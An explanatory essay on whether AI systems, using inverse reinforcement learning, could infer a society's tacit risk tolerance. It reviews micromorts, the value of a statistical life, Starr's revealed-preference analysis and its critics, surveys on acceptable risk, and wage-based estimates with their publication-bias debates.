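# Can AI systems infer a society's tacit risk tolerances from observed behaviour?

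## What does it mean to infer a society's risk tolerance from behaviour?

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a person or group will accept in exchange for a given benefit, such as higher pay, a shorter journey or a cheaper product. Most people could not put a number on their own, so engineers, economists and psychologists have long tried to estimate it from the choices people make when they take jobs, buy cars, cross roads and vote for laws. AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for a similar problem, inferring an agent's goals from its actions. If IRL worked well enough on people, an AI system might learn how much risk a society accepts, and for what benefits, without anyone having to state it.

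Suppose an AI agent plans road repairs for a city. It can close the lane beside a work crew, which delays 1,000 drivers by three minutes each, or leave the lane open, which adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that a worker dies. The delay comes to 50 hours. Leaving the lane open therefore treats 50 hours of drivers' time as worth more than one ten-thousandth of a death, or 500,000 hours (about 57 years) as worth more than one death. Closing it implies the reverse. Either choice applies a rate of exchange between time and death that nobody has given the agent, which is why it would need an estimate of the society's risk tolerance.

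Software that comes close to making such decisions is already on sale. In October 2026 Motive launched agents for vehicle fleets that can contact drivers and create maintenance work orders, according to FleetOwner's *Motive launches Agents to prevent fleet safety risks and downtime* (2026). The timing of a repair is a trade-off between cost and danger. Leaving the rate out of an agent's instructions does not make the agent neutral. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that when an agent may be forced to stop once its resources run out, the limit creates implicit trade-offs that change how the agent behaves. A delivery agent with a deadline and a budget will probably end up with some rate even if nobody chose one.

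It is also not enough to tell the agent which outcomes people like and how likely each one is. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one that does, and both put their chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at about 50%. The gamble is better on average. Nate takes it, but Kate books the mediocre restaurant. Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute the difference to how much weight each gives the bad outcome, which they call a risk attitude. They also mention a rival reading, on which Kate values reliability more than Nate does, so the difference lies in her values. Her booking fits both readings equally well, and this ambiguity accounts for much of the difficulty of learning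 from behaviour.

### Running a risk and accepting it

Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five common technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, its probability and its statistical expectation. Writers on deaths from work, traffic or pollution usually mean the probability, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 is a chance of dying, often within a year. Adding up these chances across a population gives an expected number of deaths.

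An acceptable risk is one that people are justified in running or imposing on someone else, which may differ from the risks they actually run. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a public guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, makes a related distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit while expecting someone to control it and keep reducing it where possible, whereas accepting it means taking it more or less as it stands. People can hold either attitude out of ignorance or because they have no alternative, so neither attitude proves that the risk is justified.

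Some food delivery riders in China run a risk without accepting it. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), a translation of an investigation by the magazine *Renwu*, describes riders for the platforms Meituan and Ele.me, whose software sets a time limit for every order. A Meituan station manager recalled that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders who missed the limit lost pay and could lose their jobs. One rider in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order and thought this saved him five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. In the first half of 2017, the Shanghai traffic police recorded roughly one delivery-rider casualty every two days.

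An observer who had only the riders' location records would see thousands of people risking their safety to save minutes, and might conclude that they cared little about injury. The riders said they could not contest the times the system set, so they made up the time on the road. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that the investigation caused public outrage, and that in July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" with a "moderate algorithm" that had looser limits. City News Service later reported that violations and accidents among riders had declined since the rollout of a new algorithm. Platforms were also experimenting with points in place of fines for lateness, so looser limits may not explain the whole decline. But both changes altered the riders' circumstances, and neither gave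 them a new reason to value their safety.

### Micromorts and the value of a statistical life

The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying, to make small risks of death easier to compare. HSE likens one in a million to the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains. Converted to micromorts, HSE's rough annual figures for Britain are 0.1 for lightning, 1 for a gas fire or explosion at home, 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and 10,000 for someone who rock climbs alone for five hours every weekend.

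The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their chance of death, scaled up to one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an FAQ from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Each person's risk falls by ten micromorts, so they would pay $10 per micromort.

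EPA stresses that the $10 million is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It is also an average, so it may not match any individual's preference. If half the group would pay $200 and the other half nothing, the VSL would still be $10 million.

An official VSL at least lets the road-planning agent calculate whether to close the lane. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, or $14.20 a micromort. The worker's extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death is 100 micromorts, valued at $1,420. Closing the lane causes 50 hours of delay, so the agent should close it if an hour of a driver's time is worth less than $28.40. There is a long-running dispute over how economists derive such a VSL from wages and purchases,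 and how far to trust the estimates.

Evidence for a VSL comes from stated and revealed preferences. Researchers infer stated preferences from answers to a survey or a hypothetical choice, as in the example of the 100,000 people. They infer revealed preferences from what people do, and EPA mentions purchases of car safety options and smoke detectors. Suppose a smoke detector costs $30 and lowers the buyer's chance of dying by three micromorts over its working life. Someone who buys it seems willing to pay at least $10 a micromort, and someone who does not seems willing to pay at most $10, so one decision gives only a bound. Even that bound assumes that the shopper roughly knew the reduction in risk and that nothing else, such as a landlord's rule or an insurance discount, prompted the purchase. In a survey, researchers can tell people the odds, but the people answering do not have to pay.

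The same calculation is misleading for the delivery riders. One of them remembered earning 6.5 yuan for a trip. If riding against traffic added one micromort to the trip (an invented figure) and he did it to keep the fee, a naive calculation would put his VSL at 6.5 million yuan. If the platform then doubled its fines for lateness, riders would probably ride against traffic more often, and an analyst who ignored the fines would conclude that they now valued their lives less.

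### What inverse reinforcement learning takes in and gives out

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to the economists' revealed preference. IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect reward. A state is the situation at one moment. For a driver approaching an amber light, it is the car's speed, its distance from the junction and the colour of the light. An action is something the driver can do in that state, here brake or carry on. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, so it fully describes how the driver behaves, including in rare situations. A reward function scores states and actions numerically to represent what the driver is trying to achieve. The driver wants the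 highest total score over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

Risk tolerance can enter as a number inside the reward function. Suppose the score for each step is

R = −t − c × m

where t is the number of minutes lost, m is the number of micromorts run, and c is the number of minutes the driver would give up to avoid one micromort. Let stopping at the light cost one minute and carrying on cost 0.1 micromort. A driver who always takes the better-scoring action stops if c is above 10 and carries on if it is below. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function, with c filled in, and looks for a good policy. IRL runs in the opposite direction. It takes in a policy, or in practice a sample of someone's behaviour, usually together with a description of how actions lead from one state to the next. It gives out a reward function that would account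 for the behaviour, and in this example that means an estimate of c.

To infer the reward function from the actions, the learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the two are linked. If the learner assumes that drivers always choose optimally, a single stop at the light shows that c is at least 10. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people take every action with some probability and better actions more often. A single stop is then weak evidence, so the learner has to observe many lights with different waits and dangers. False beliefs cause a worse problem. A driver who thinks the junction is ten times safer than it is will run the light even if c is as high as 99, and a learner that uses the true danger will conclude that c is below 10. Mathematicians have worked out exactly how much of a reward function a learner can recover under the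 standard behavioural models, and where small errors in the model cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

### Prediction, preference and standard

Someone could use a system that learns from a society's behaviour to predict what people will do, to infer the preference behind what they do, or to set a standard for what may be done to them. The system can predict behaviour accurately without having found the preference, and even a correctly inferred preference may not be the right standard.

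Prediction is the least demanding goal. Given enough location records, a model might forecast quite accurately how many riders will run red lights under a 38-minute limit, and the traffic police could use the forecast. Skalse and Abate observe that when the aim is to imitate behaviour, it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences match the person's true intentions, so long as they help the imitation.

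The riders may not much mind the danger, or they may mind it a great deal but fear fines and dismissal more. Both hypotheses explain why they ran red lights under the 38-minute limit, but they predict different behaviour if the limit is raised to 60 minutes. Riders who do not much mind the danger would keep speeding to fit in more orders, while riders who were afraid of being penalised would slow down. We cannot tell which hypothesis is right from records in which every rider is short of time, however many records we have. This situation, in which several preferences explain the same behaviour equally well, is called partial identifiability.

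Suppose the learner somehow gets past that, and establishes that riders who know the odds would freely take on one micromort for 6.5 yuan. That figure still wouldn't show how much danger they may impose on other people. Chuang recounts that in February 2018 a speeding rider in Shanghai ran over a pedestrian, one of the founders of the emergency departments at two of the city's hospitals, who died after a month in intensive care. There is a respectable argument for using the riders' figure as a standard, since a government that buys safety at the rate people pay for themselves is at least following their judgement and not its own. EPA gives the economic version, in which a policy passes the test if those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose. But nobody has to pay the compensation, and EPA itself says that the test ignores who receives the benefits and who bears the costs.

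According to HSE, people demand that the risks others impose on them be very low compared with the ones they accept for themselves. A dam endangers the people who live near it, while people further away share in the benefits, and HSE concludes that public discussion, representative institutions and the law have to settle such cases. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, likewise argues that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone it may affect.

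There may be no single number to infer. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that no all-purpose figure expresses acceptable risk for a society, because every such problem is a choice between alternatives and the answer depends on which are available. The road worker's 1 in 10,000 risk might be acceptable if the only other option were to let the road fall apart, but it would be much harder to defend if a $200 barrier could remove most of it.

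## What happened when acceptable risk was first read from accident statistics?

Engineers and regulators still wanted a general figure for acceptable risk, and some hoped to find one in records of deaths. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a former head of the nuclear company Atomics International, published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in the journal *Science*. He assumed that society had, through trial, error and correction, reached an acceptable balance between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. An analyst who accepted this could use accident statistics and economic data to work out how much danger people would tolerate, without having to ask them.

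Starr also stated two assumptions, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes from his paper. He assumed that national accident records are adequate to reveal consistent patterns of deaths from technology in public use, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be used for prediction. These assumptions would support a forecast, or perhaps an estimate of a preference, but treating the result as a measure of acceptable risk also requires the premise about trial and error.

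### Deaths per hour and benefits in dollars

Starr expressed risk as the chance of dying per hour of exposure. The choice of unit greatly affects comparisons between activities. In HSE's rough annual figures, a weekend rock climber's risk is ten times that of high-risk groups in industries such as mining. But the climber climbs for about 260 hours a year and a miner works perhaps 2,000, so the climber's risk per hour is nearly 80 times as high.

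He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and smoking, he used the amount that the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, he used what the activity contributed to a person's income. An activity is voluntary if the people taking part decide for themselves whether the benefit is worth the risk. A skier judges the slope by her own values and can go home if she dislikes it, whereas companies and regulators choose the level of danger for someone who lives near a power station.

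When Starr plotted risk against benefit, voluntary activities carried roughly a thousand times more risk than involuntary ones for the same benefit. He took this to indicate how much more risk the public will accept when exposure is voluntary. In both groups, risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit would carry eight times the risk. He saw a similar pattern among miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their hourly wage.

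Starr also found that as car travel spread during the twentieth century, its risk fell and then levelled off slightly below the risk of dying from disease. Disease killed a little under 1% of Americans a year in the 1960s, or about one micromort an hour. Since so much of the population travelled by car, Starr thought the level probably represented a true judgement by society, and he suggested that people use the risk of disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks. Assuming that society expected some long-range benefit from the Vietnam War, he found that the war's risk to society as a whole was also not very different from the risk of disease. That average included many people who had no prospect of fighting.

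Readers disagreed about whether Starr was describing a balance or recommending one. The Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked the paper in a newspaper column in January 1970. By his account, Starr counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and treated that number as the balance society had settled on between the harms and benefits of electricity. If a nuclear accident caused ten fatal cancers, a nuclear plant could have one every two and a half years and still match that rate. The owners' wish to protect their investment for 30 years would then set a stricter limit. Lederberg thought these were the wrong questions, because nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and the calculation left out fetal injury and genetic mutation.

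In a letter sent from UCLA (1970) six days after the column's date, Starr replied that he had described the historical balance between benefit and risk to gain some insight into the social value criteria implicit in it, and had not tried to establish or advocate such criteria. He said he had counted only deaths because this was the first phase of what should be a fuller study, and that he had meant the comparison with nuclear power to show that protecting capital can require more safety than public opinion does. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but calling the historical balance "acceptable" is already a value judgement. Otway and Cohen, who were sympathetic to Starr, understood his aim as finding criteria for national decisions. They also noticed that other writers often cited his formulas without his caveats, as if they were "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

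### Refitting the same data

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data, beginning with the miners. Starr had compared accident rates with total wages, but a worker in a perfectly safe job also earns a wage. Otway and Cohen used a government survey of coal mining to estimate the pay for basic services at about $2.00 an hour in 1967, and they subtracted this from every wage. The accident rate rose roughly in a straight line with the remainder, which they treated as compensation for risk.

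If risk rises in a straight line with pay above a base wage, it can appear to rise with the cube of the total wage. With a base of $2.00, a 1% rise in a $3.00 wage is three cents, or 3% of the dollar above the base. Risk proportional to pay above the base would therefore also rise by 3%, which is about what a third-power law would give near that wage.

The correction also has problems. Textbooks on wage administration that Otway and Cohen consulted attributed at most 10% of an industrial wage to hazard, or 30 cents out of $3.00, so most of the supposed risk compensation probably paid for something else. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than smaller ones, even though the smaller mines had higher accident rates. When Connolly and Mazur added other mining industries and data from several states, they concluded that the figures did not justify inferring any general relationship. Economists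 later developed much more careful ways of separating pay for danger from pay for skill.

For the wider set of voluntary activities, Otway and Cohen used Starr's data unchanged and found by computer that the best-fitting power was 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on only four points, which were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Without it, the other three points showed risk rising as roughly the sixth power of benefit. On these fits, doubling the benefit would multiply the risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones, compared with Starr's eight for both.

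Two curves of such different steepness eventually cross, so no single ratio separates them. With powers of 1.8 and 6, a thousandfold gap at one level of benefit would vanish at a level about five times higher. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the possibility of avoiding exposure are important to whether people accept a risk, but they thought any numerical ratio drawn from these data was speculative.

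Otway and Cohen did not offer the sixth power as a discovery about society either, because with so few points, moving any one of them could change the curve drastically. The point for electric power, for example, could reasonably be moved a long way. Starr estimated how much national income would fall without electricity and arrived at a benefit of about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of income per head. Otway and Cohen instead used the total output of the American electricity, gas and sanitary services industries. Even when they credited all of it to electricity, the benefit came to only about $100 per person. They did not claim that either figure was correct. But if accepted risk rose with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit would correspond to a thousandfold difference in accepted risk, as large as the gap Starr had found between voluntary and involuntary activities.

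The disease yardstick had a different weakness. Car travel spread as its risk fell, but while participation rose about sevenfold, disposable income after inflation rose about fourfold, so people may have bought cars because they could at last afford them. Otway and Cohen raised this explanation, without trying to prove it, to show that a falling risk and a growing number of drivers do not establish that one caused the other, still less that drivers were comparing the risk of driving with the risk of dying of disease.

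They concluded that Starr's results were "excessively sensitive to the assumptions made and the handling of data", and that simple mathematical laws of this kind probably do not exist. The objection applies equally to a machine that learns from the same records. Better curve-fitting might have avoided the mistake about the powers, but it could not show whether electricity is worth $100 or $1,000 a year to a person.

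### Asking people whether the risks are acceptable

If trial and error had produced an acceptable balance, most people should consider present risks about right. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by surveying 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power.

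In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the procedure in detail because they repeated it 35 years later. Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society and others rated its risk of death, scoring the lowest item 10 and the rest relative to it. Everyone then decided whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one at which more safety would not justify restricting or altering the activity. Participants also read that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but somewhat like voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety.

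In 1978, half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was appropriate, and 10% that it could be riskier. This counts against Starr's premise, at least for these people. Fischhoff and his co-authors described the League as generally liberal and environmentally minded, and its members may have wanted more safety than other Americans. They were also judging risks as they perceived them, and might have made fewer demands for safety if they had seen the accident statistics.

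People can also drive every day and think that cars should be safer without contradicting themselves. They have only judged driving better than the other ways of making the trip, and they can still want an option nobody has offered them, such as the same car with better brakes.

The survey partly supported Starr on benefits. The researchers calculated each activity's acceptable risk by dividing its perceived risk by the factor by which participants wanted it reduced. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, with correlations of 0.42 among the people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between activities. Current perceived risk had little systematic relation to benefit. The League members therefore agreed with Starr that a more useful activity can justify more danger, but they did not think that existing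 risks followed this rule.

When Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans online in 2013, participants judged that an activity should be safer in only 26% of cases, and that its risk was appropriate in 66%. The researchers thought the most likely explanation for the difference was that many of the activities had become less dangerous, though their sample was also more diverse than the League sample. The link between acceptable risk and benefit did not reappear. I hesitate to read much into that, because some answers about particular activities are hard to believe. On average, participants wanted skiing to be between seven and twelve times safer, but were content with the risk from handguns, which they rated the most dangerous item on the list.

 

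The surveys also complicate the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk. Participants in both years rated each activity on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded its risk was. In 1978 these ratings could be summarised by two broad dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, which helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. In 2013 the activities rated less voluntary also strongly tended to be rated less controllable and newer. If people demand more safety from nuclear power than from skiing, they may be objecting to lack of choice, lack of control or novelty, and a comparison of 30 activities can hardly separate these reasons.

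People also don't necessarily classify activities as Starr did. On a scale from 1 for voluntary to 7 for involuntary, the 2013 participants rated commercial aviation 2.9 and motor vehicles 3.0, both closer to voluntary. These activities were two of the three usable points on Starr's involuntary curve. Opinions may have shifted since 1969, but reclassifying both as voluntary would leave electric power as the only involuntary activity with a measured benefit.

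### What the method takes for granted

In their 1980 review, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues criticised the revealed-preference method for assuming that people made informed choices, had real alternatives and have kept the same values, and that their past behaviour is a guide to what is right.

It is difficult to tell from accident records whether people knowingly accepted a risk. Otway and Cohen point out that people respond to the risks they perceive, while the records contain only the actual levels. Many Americans who smoked in the 1960s had started before the Surgeon General's report of 1964 publicised the link with lung cancer. Their deaths would appear in the data as evidence of the risk they were willing to accept in order to smoke, although some of them had never heard of that risk.

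Lederberg's column illustrates why alternatives matter. He could buy safer wiring, look after his appliances and teach his family about electrical hazards, and what he spent on the last bit of protection gave some measure of how much he valued it. He had no comparable way to buy protection from a nuclear accident, and was not sure where he could emigrate to avoid one. Starr answered that people use electricity at home in the same way whether it comes from coal or uranium, but agreed that the point bore on the difference between voluntary and involuntary exposure. Fischhoff later gave the example of a middle-aged worker and a child who live beside a polluting plant. The worker chose his house for its low price and short commute, while the child's parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. Both may face the same risk, but only the worker's choice of house is evidence of the risk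 he would accept.

Even a well-informed choice can go out of date. Otway and Cohen doubted that old preferences would last long when technology was changing society so quickly. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that the share of Americans who smoked fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011, so a forecast based on the earlier behaviour would have been badly wrong. People may have come to value their lives more, learned more about the danger, or faced higher prices and more restrictions. The smoking rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

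People also take risks for reasons that a measure of money and deaths leaves out. Otway and Cohen mention prestige. Lederberg, in *Note on Starr's analysis*, adds thrills, which complicate the analysis because the danger may be part of what a climber wants. He also asks where one activity ends and another begins. An analyst could put all knives in one category or sort them by length and sharpness, and each grouping would give a different risk for the same behaviour.

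The assumption that the past is a guide to what is right differs from the others because no amount of data could confirm it. If every driver in 1969 had known the odds, had good alternatives and held stable values, Starr's method would have given a sound estimate of the risk that drivers tolerated for the benefits of driving. Without further argument, that estimate would not show that it is acceptable for a new technology with similar benefits to kill as many people, particularly if those people are not the ones who benefit.

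The best defence of revealed preferences is that they come from decisions with real consequences. Otway and Cohen acknowledge this advantage and add that the method avoids the artificiality of the laboratory. A League member could ask for safer cars at no cost to herself, but a buyer has to pay for one. This defence works only when the person choosing knows about the danger, can refuse it and bears the cost of avoiding it. National totals mix people in that position with people who are not, and Starr had no way to separate them. Economists have tried to do so with records of individual workers and buyers.

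## What do wages and purchases say about the price people put on risk?

Someone who takes a more dangerous job because it pays more trades some safety for money. Most revealed-preference estimates of the VSL come from these trades and rest on a simple model of what the worker wants. *What Determines the Value of Life?* (Mrozek and Taylor, 2001) cites a 1974 paper by Jones-Lee for the model.

### From utility to a rate of exchange

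Let p be a worker's chance of dying this year and w her wealth. Her utility, a numerical measure of how well off she is by her own lights, is U(w) if she lives and V(w) if she dies. V need not be zero, because she may care about what she leaves to her children. Her expected utility is

(1 − p) × U(w) + p × V(w)

If her risk rises by a tiny amount Δp, her expected utility falls by Δp times the gap between U(w) and V(w). If her wealth rises by a small amount Δw, her expected utility rises by Δw times the expected marginal utility of money. This is the utility of one more dollar if she lives, U′(w), and if she dies, V′(w), each weighted by its probability. The money exactly makes up for the danger when the gain equals the loss, and the rate at which that happens is her VSL:

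VSL = Δw / Δp = [U(w) − V(w)] / [(1 − p) × U′(w) + p × V′(w)]

A high VSL can therefore mean that someone gets a great deal out of being alive, or that another dollar matters little to her. A poor worker may be as attached to life as a rich one and still have a lower VSL because she needs the dollar more. Mrozek and Taylor note that the compensation a worker wants for a given extra risk should rise with her income and with the risk she already faces. The second effect arises because money is usually worth less to someone who is less likely to be alive to spend it.

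The formula holds only for small changes in risk. Suppose two invented workers, Ana and Ben, each have $1 million, face almost no risk at present and care nothing about bequests, so V is zero for both. Ana's utility while alive is w to the power 0.1, which gives her a VSL of $10 million. She would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death for $100. At that rate, she would accept a 20% chance of death for $2 million, but her utility function implies that she would want about $8.3 million. Her price rises without limit as death becomes certain.

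Ben's utility levels off as he gets richer. It is now 0.9 and rising at a rate of 0.09 per million dollars, but it can never exceed 1. His VSL is 0.9 divided by 0.09, which is also $10 million, so he too would take the 1 in 100,000 risk for $100. But he would refuse a 20% risk at any price, because an 80% chance of a utility of at most 1 is worse than the 0.9 he already has. The largest risk he would accept for any amount of money is just under 10%.

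Ana and Ben have the same VSL but completely different limits, so a learner that observed them only in ordinary jobs could not tell them apart. In 85% of the samples that Mrozek and Taylor reviewed, workers faced an average risk below 2 in 10,000 a year. *Risk guideposts for a safer society* (Viscusi, 2019) calls the quantities economists estimate "local risk-money tradeoffs".

### Reading the rate from wages

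Otway and Cohen had tried to isolate pay for danger by subtracting a base wage. Economists now use a hedonic wage regression, which splits a wage into parts that go with different features of the worker and the job. A common version is

ln(wage) = α + β × X + δ × D + γ × r + ε

The left side is the natural logarithm of a worker's wage, so the coefficients on the right are roughly percentage changes in pay. α is a baseline. X lists the worker's characteristics, such as age, education and experience, and β gives their effects on pay. D lists features of the job other than danger, such as whether it involves supervising people, and δ gives their effects. r is the risk of death on the job, and ε covers everything the analyst has not measured. The VSL depends on γ, which gives the difference in pay between jobs that differ in risk but are alike in every other measured respect.

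Suppose r counts deaths per 10,000 workers a year and γ is 0.016. One more death per 10,000 then goes with about 1.6% more pay, or $800 a year for someone who earns $50,000. Ten thousand such workers would earn $8 million more in total and suffer one more death, so the VSL is $8 million. In Mrozek and Taylor's example in dollars, the same extra risk adds 35 cents to the hourly wage, or $700 over 2,000 hours, so the VSL is $7 million.

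To read γ as a preference, the analyst has to assume that workers know the risks and can move freely between jobs. A worker would then keep choosing riskier jobs until the extra pay equalled the least he would accept for the extra danger. At that point, the market premium is also the rate at which he is willing to trade safety for pay.

The wage premium for risk is small, which makes it hard to measure. With a γ of 0.016 and a fatality risk of 2 in 10,000, it is about 3% of pay. If some unmeasured feature of dangerous jobs adds another 1% to pay for each death per 10,000 workers, the estimated VSL rises by $5 million.

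Studies of purchases work similarly, using a product's price instead of a wage. If two cars differ only in how well they protect the driver, the difference in price divided by the difference in risk gives a VSL. Cars also differ in comfort, size and prestige, so the analyst has to measure the value of those differences and subtract it.

### The pooled estimates

The largest synthesis so far is *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, published in 2025. It covers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries, but its central values use only the 2,400 or so estimates published from 2009 onwards. The OECD pooled hedonic wage studies and consumer-market studies, which use revealed preferences, with contingent valuation surveys and choice experiments, which use stated preferences. The surveys ask people what they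 would pay for a smaller risk, and the experiments ask them to choose between options that differ in risk and price.

The OECD chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives means of $7.1 million for OECD countries, $8.4 million for the European Union and $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars. Its figure for the world is $2.7 million, adjusted down from an average of $5.5 million because the studies come disproportionately from rich countries. For this adjustment, the OECD assumed that a country with half the income per head has half the VSL.

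Across old and new studies together, the chapter *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* reports an average VSL of $8.4 million from wages and $3.5 million from purchases. Combined, these revealed-preference studies average $6.4 million, close to the $6.3 million from stated preferences, but that agreement depends on how many wage and purchase studies exist. The OECD does not know why purchases give lower values. One possible reason is that a buyer who would have paid far more for a safety device still pays only the shop price. There are also few purchase studies, so their average is uncertain.

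Individual estimates vary far more than these averages. *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, another chapter of the same report, gives a mean of $7.8 million across all the estimates, a median of $5.0 million and a standard deviation of $9.0 million, even after the OECD removed the most extreme 3.5%. Among the newer surveys, restoring the 1.4% of estimates it removed would raise the mean from $7.3 million to $60 million.

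Starr assumed that preferences last long enough to support predictions, but the OECD found little evidence either way. It cites a survey in China that gave a VSL 25 times as high when researchers repeated it 11 years later. Incomes had grown quickly, but that would explain the change only if the VSL rises about three times as fast as income, which is more than most studies find.

Newbold, Dockins and colleagues (2025), in *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses*, used 113 estimates from 19 studies, all with American data. They treated each estimate as the true average VSL of American adults plus three errors: one shared by all estimates from the same study or sample, one specific to that estimate, and one from sampling. They first averaged the estimates within each group, then averaged the groups, giving more weight to the more precise figures at both stages. One study supplied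 25 of the estimates, and this procedure keeps it from counting 25 times.

Newbold and colleagues suggest a central value of about $8 million in 2020 dollars, with a range of $6 million to $10 million. The range contains 38 of the 49 results they obtained by varying the method and the data. They present these figures to demonstrate the estimator, not as official values.

Averaging removes errors only if they tend to cancel out. Newbold and colleagues explain that their estimator is unbiased if flaws in study design are as likely to raise the VSL as to lower it, and if researchers and journals do not select results by their size. Critics of the wage studies dispute both conditions.

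### Results that nobody publishes

Suppose the true VSL is $2 million and a small study measures it with a standard error of $2 million. By the usual convention, its estimate is statistically significant only if it is about $4 million or more. If researchers publish only significant results, every published estimate from a study of this size will be at least about twice the true value. The bias is smaller in more precise studies. When noisy studies report systematically higher values than precise ones, analysts suspect selective publication, and they can extrapolate the pattern to guess what a perfectly precise study would find.

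In *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (2012), Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles applied a correction of this sort to wage studies, which lowered the average VSL by 70–80%. They reused 39 estimates that an earlier team had pooled. According to Newbold and colleagues, the earlier team's results ranged from $7.5 million to $12.6 million in 2020 dollars, and the corrected results ranged from $1.3 million to $2.8 million. The same problem affects survey estimates. When Masterman and Viscusi corrected 1,148 of them in 2020, no version of their analysis gave a VSL above $1 million.

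W. Kip Viscusi, the economist most closely associated with wage-based estimates, accepts that selection is a problem but thinks that better data largely solve it. For *The Role of Publication Selection Bias* (2015), he collected 550 estimates from studies that took their risks from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, an official US count of deaths at work. Newbold and colleagues report that these estimates showed relatively little bias. Viscusi later found significant bias in a larger international collection, but his corrected value was still $8.8 million.

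Newbold and colleagues tried corrections of their own. One lowered their central estimate from $7.9 million to $4.8 million when they pooled all the data, or to $6.1 million when they gave revealed and stated preferences equal weight. They consider the evidence of selection in their data modest.

The OECD made no correction, partly because no official guidance recommends one and partly because the methods assume that an estimate and its standard error are unrelated unless results have been reported selectively. That assumption is questionable for wage studies. To turn γ into dollars, an analyst multiplies both the coefficient and its standard error by the average wage, so a study of well-paid workers will tend to report a higher VSL and a larger standard error than a study of cleaners, even without selective reporting. The 70–80% figure may well be too large for this reason. A true correction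 of zero would still be surprising, because it is awkward to publish a finding that workers accept danger for no extra pay.

### Do dangerous jobs pay more?

Flaws in the design of wage studies do not obviously cancel out either. Skilled workers can often get both better pay and safer conditions. If the data don't fully capture skill, the study will underestimate how much extra a given worker is paid for danger, and the VSL will come out too low. Missing facts about employers can have the opposite effect. A very profitable industry might pay everyone well, including its cleaners, and also be dangerous. In a regression that leaves out the industry's profits, the extra pay will look like compensation for the danger.

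The economist J. Paul Leigh argued in 1995 that pay differences between industries were inflating the estimated risk premium on a large scale. Most studies at the time used average death rates by industry, so any dangerous industry that paid well for other reasons would raise the estimate. Mrozek and Taylor report that when Leigh added indicators for broad industries, risk no longer significantly predicted wages. They took his criticism into account when they analysed 203 estimates from 33 studies. The plain average was about $6 million in 1998 dollars, but they concluded that good practice supported only $1.5 million to $2.5 million.

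Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, used an American household survey from 1982 and found that the measured reward for risk changed dramatically when they added variables describing each industry. Their strongest finding was that, among non-union workers, higher risk probably went with lower pay.

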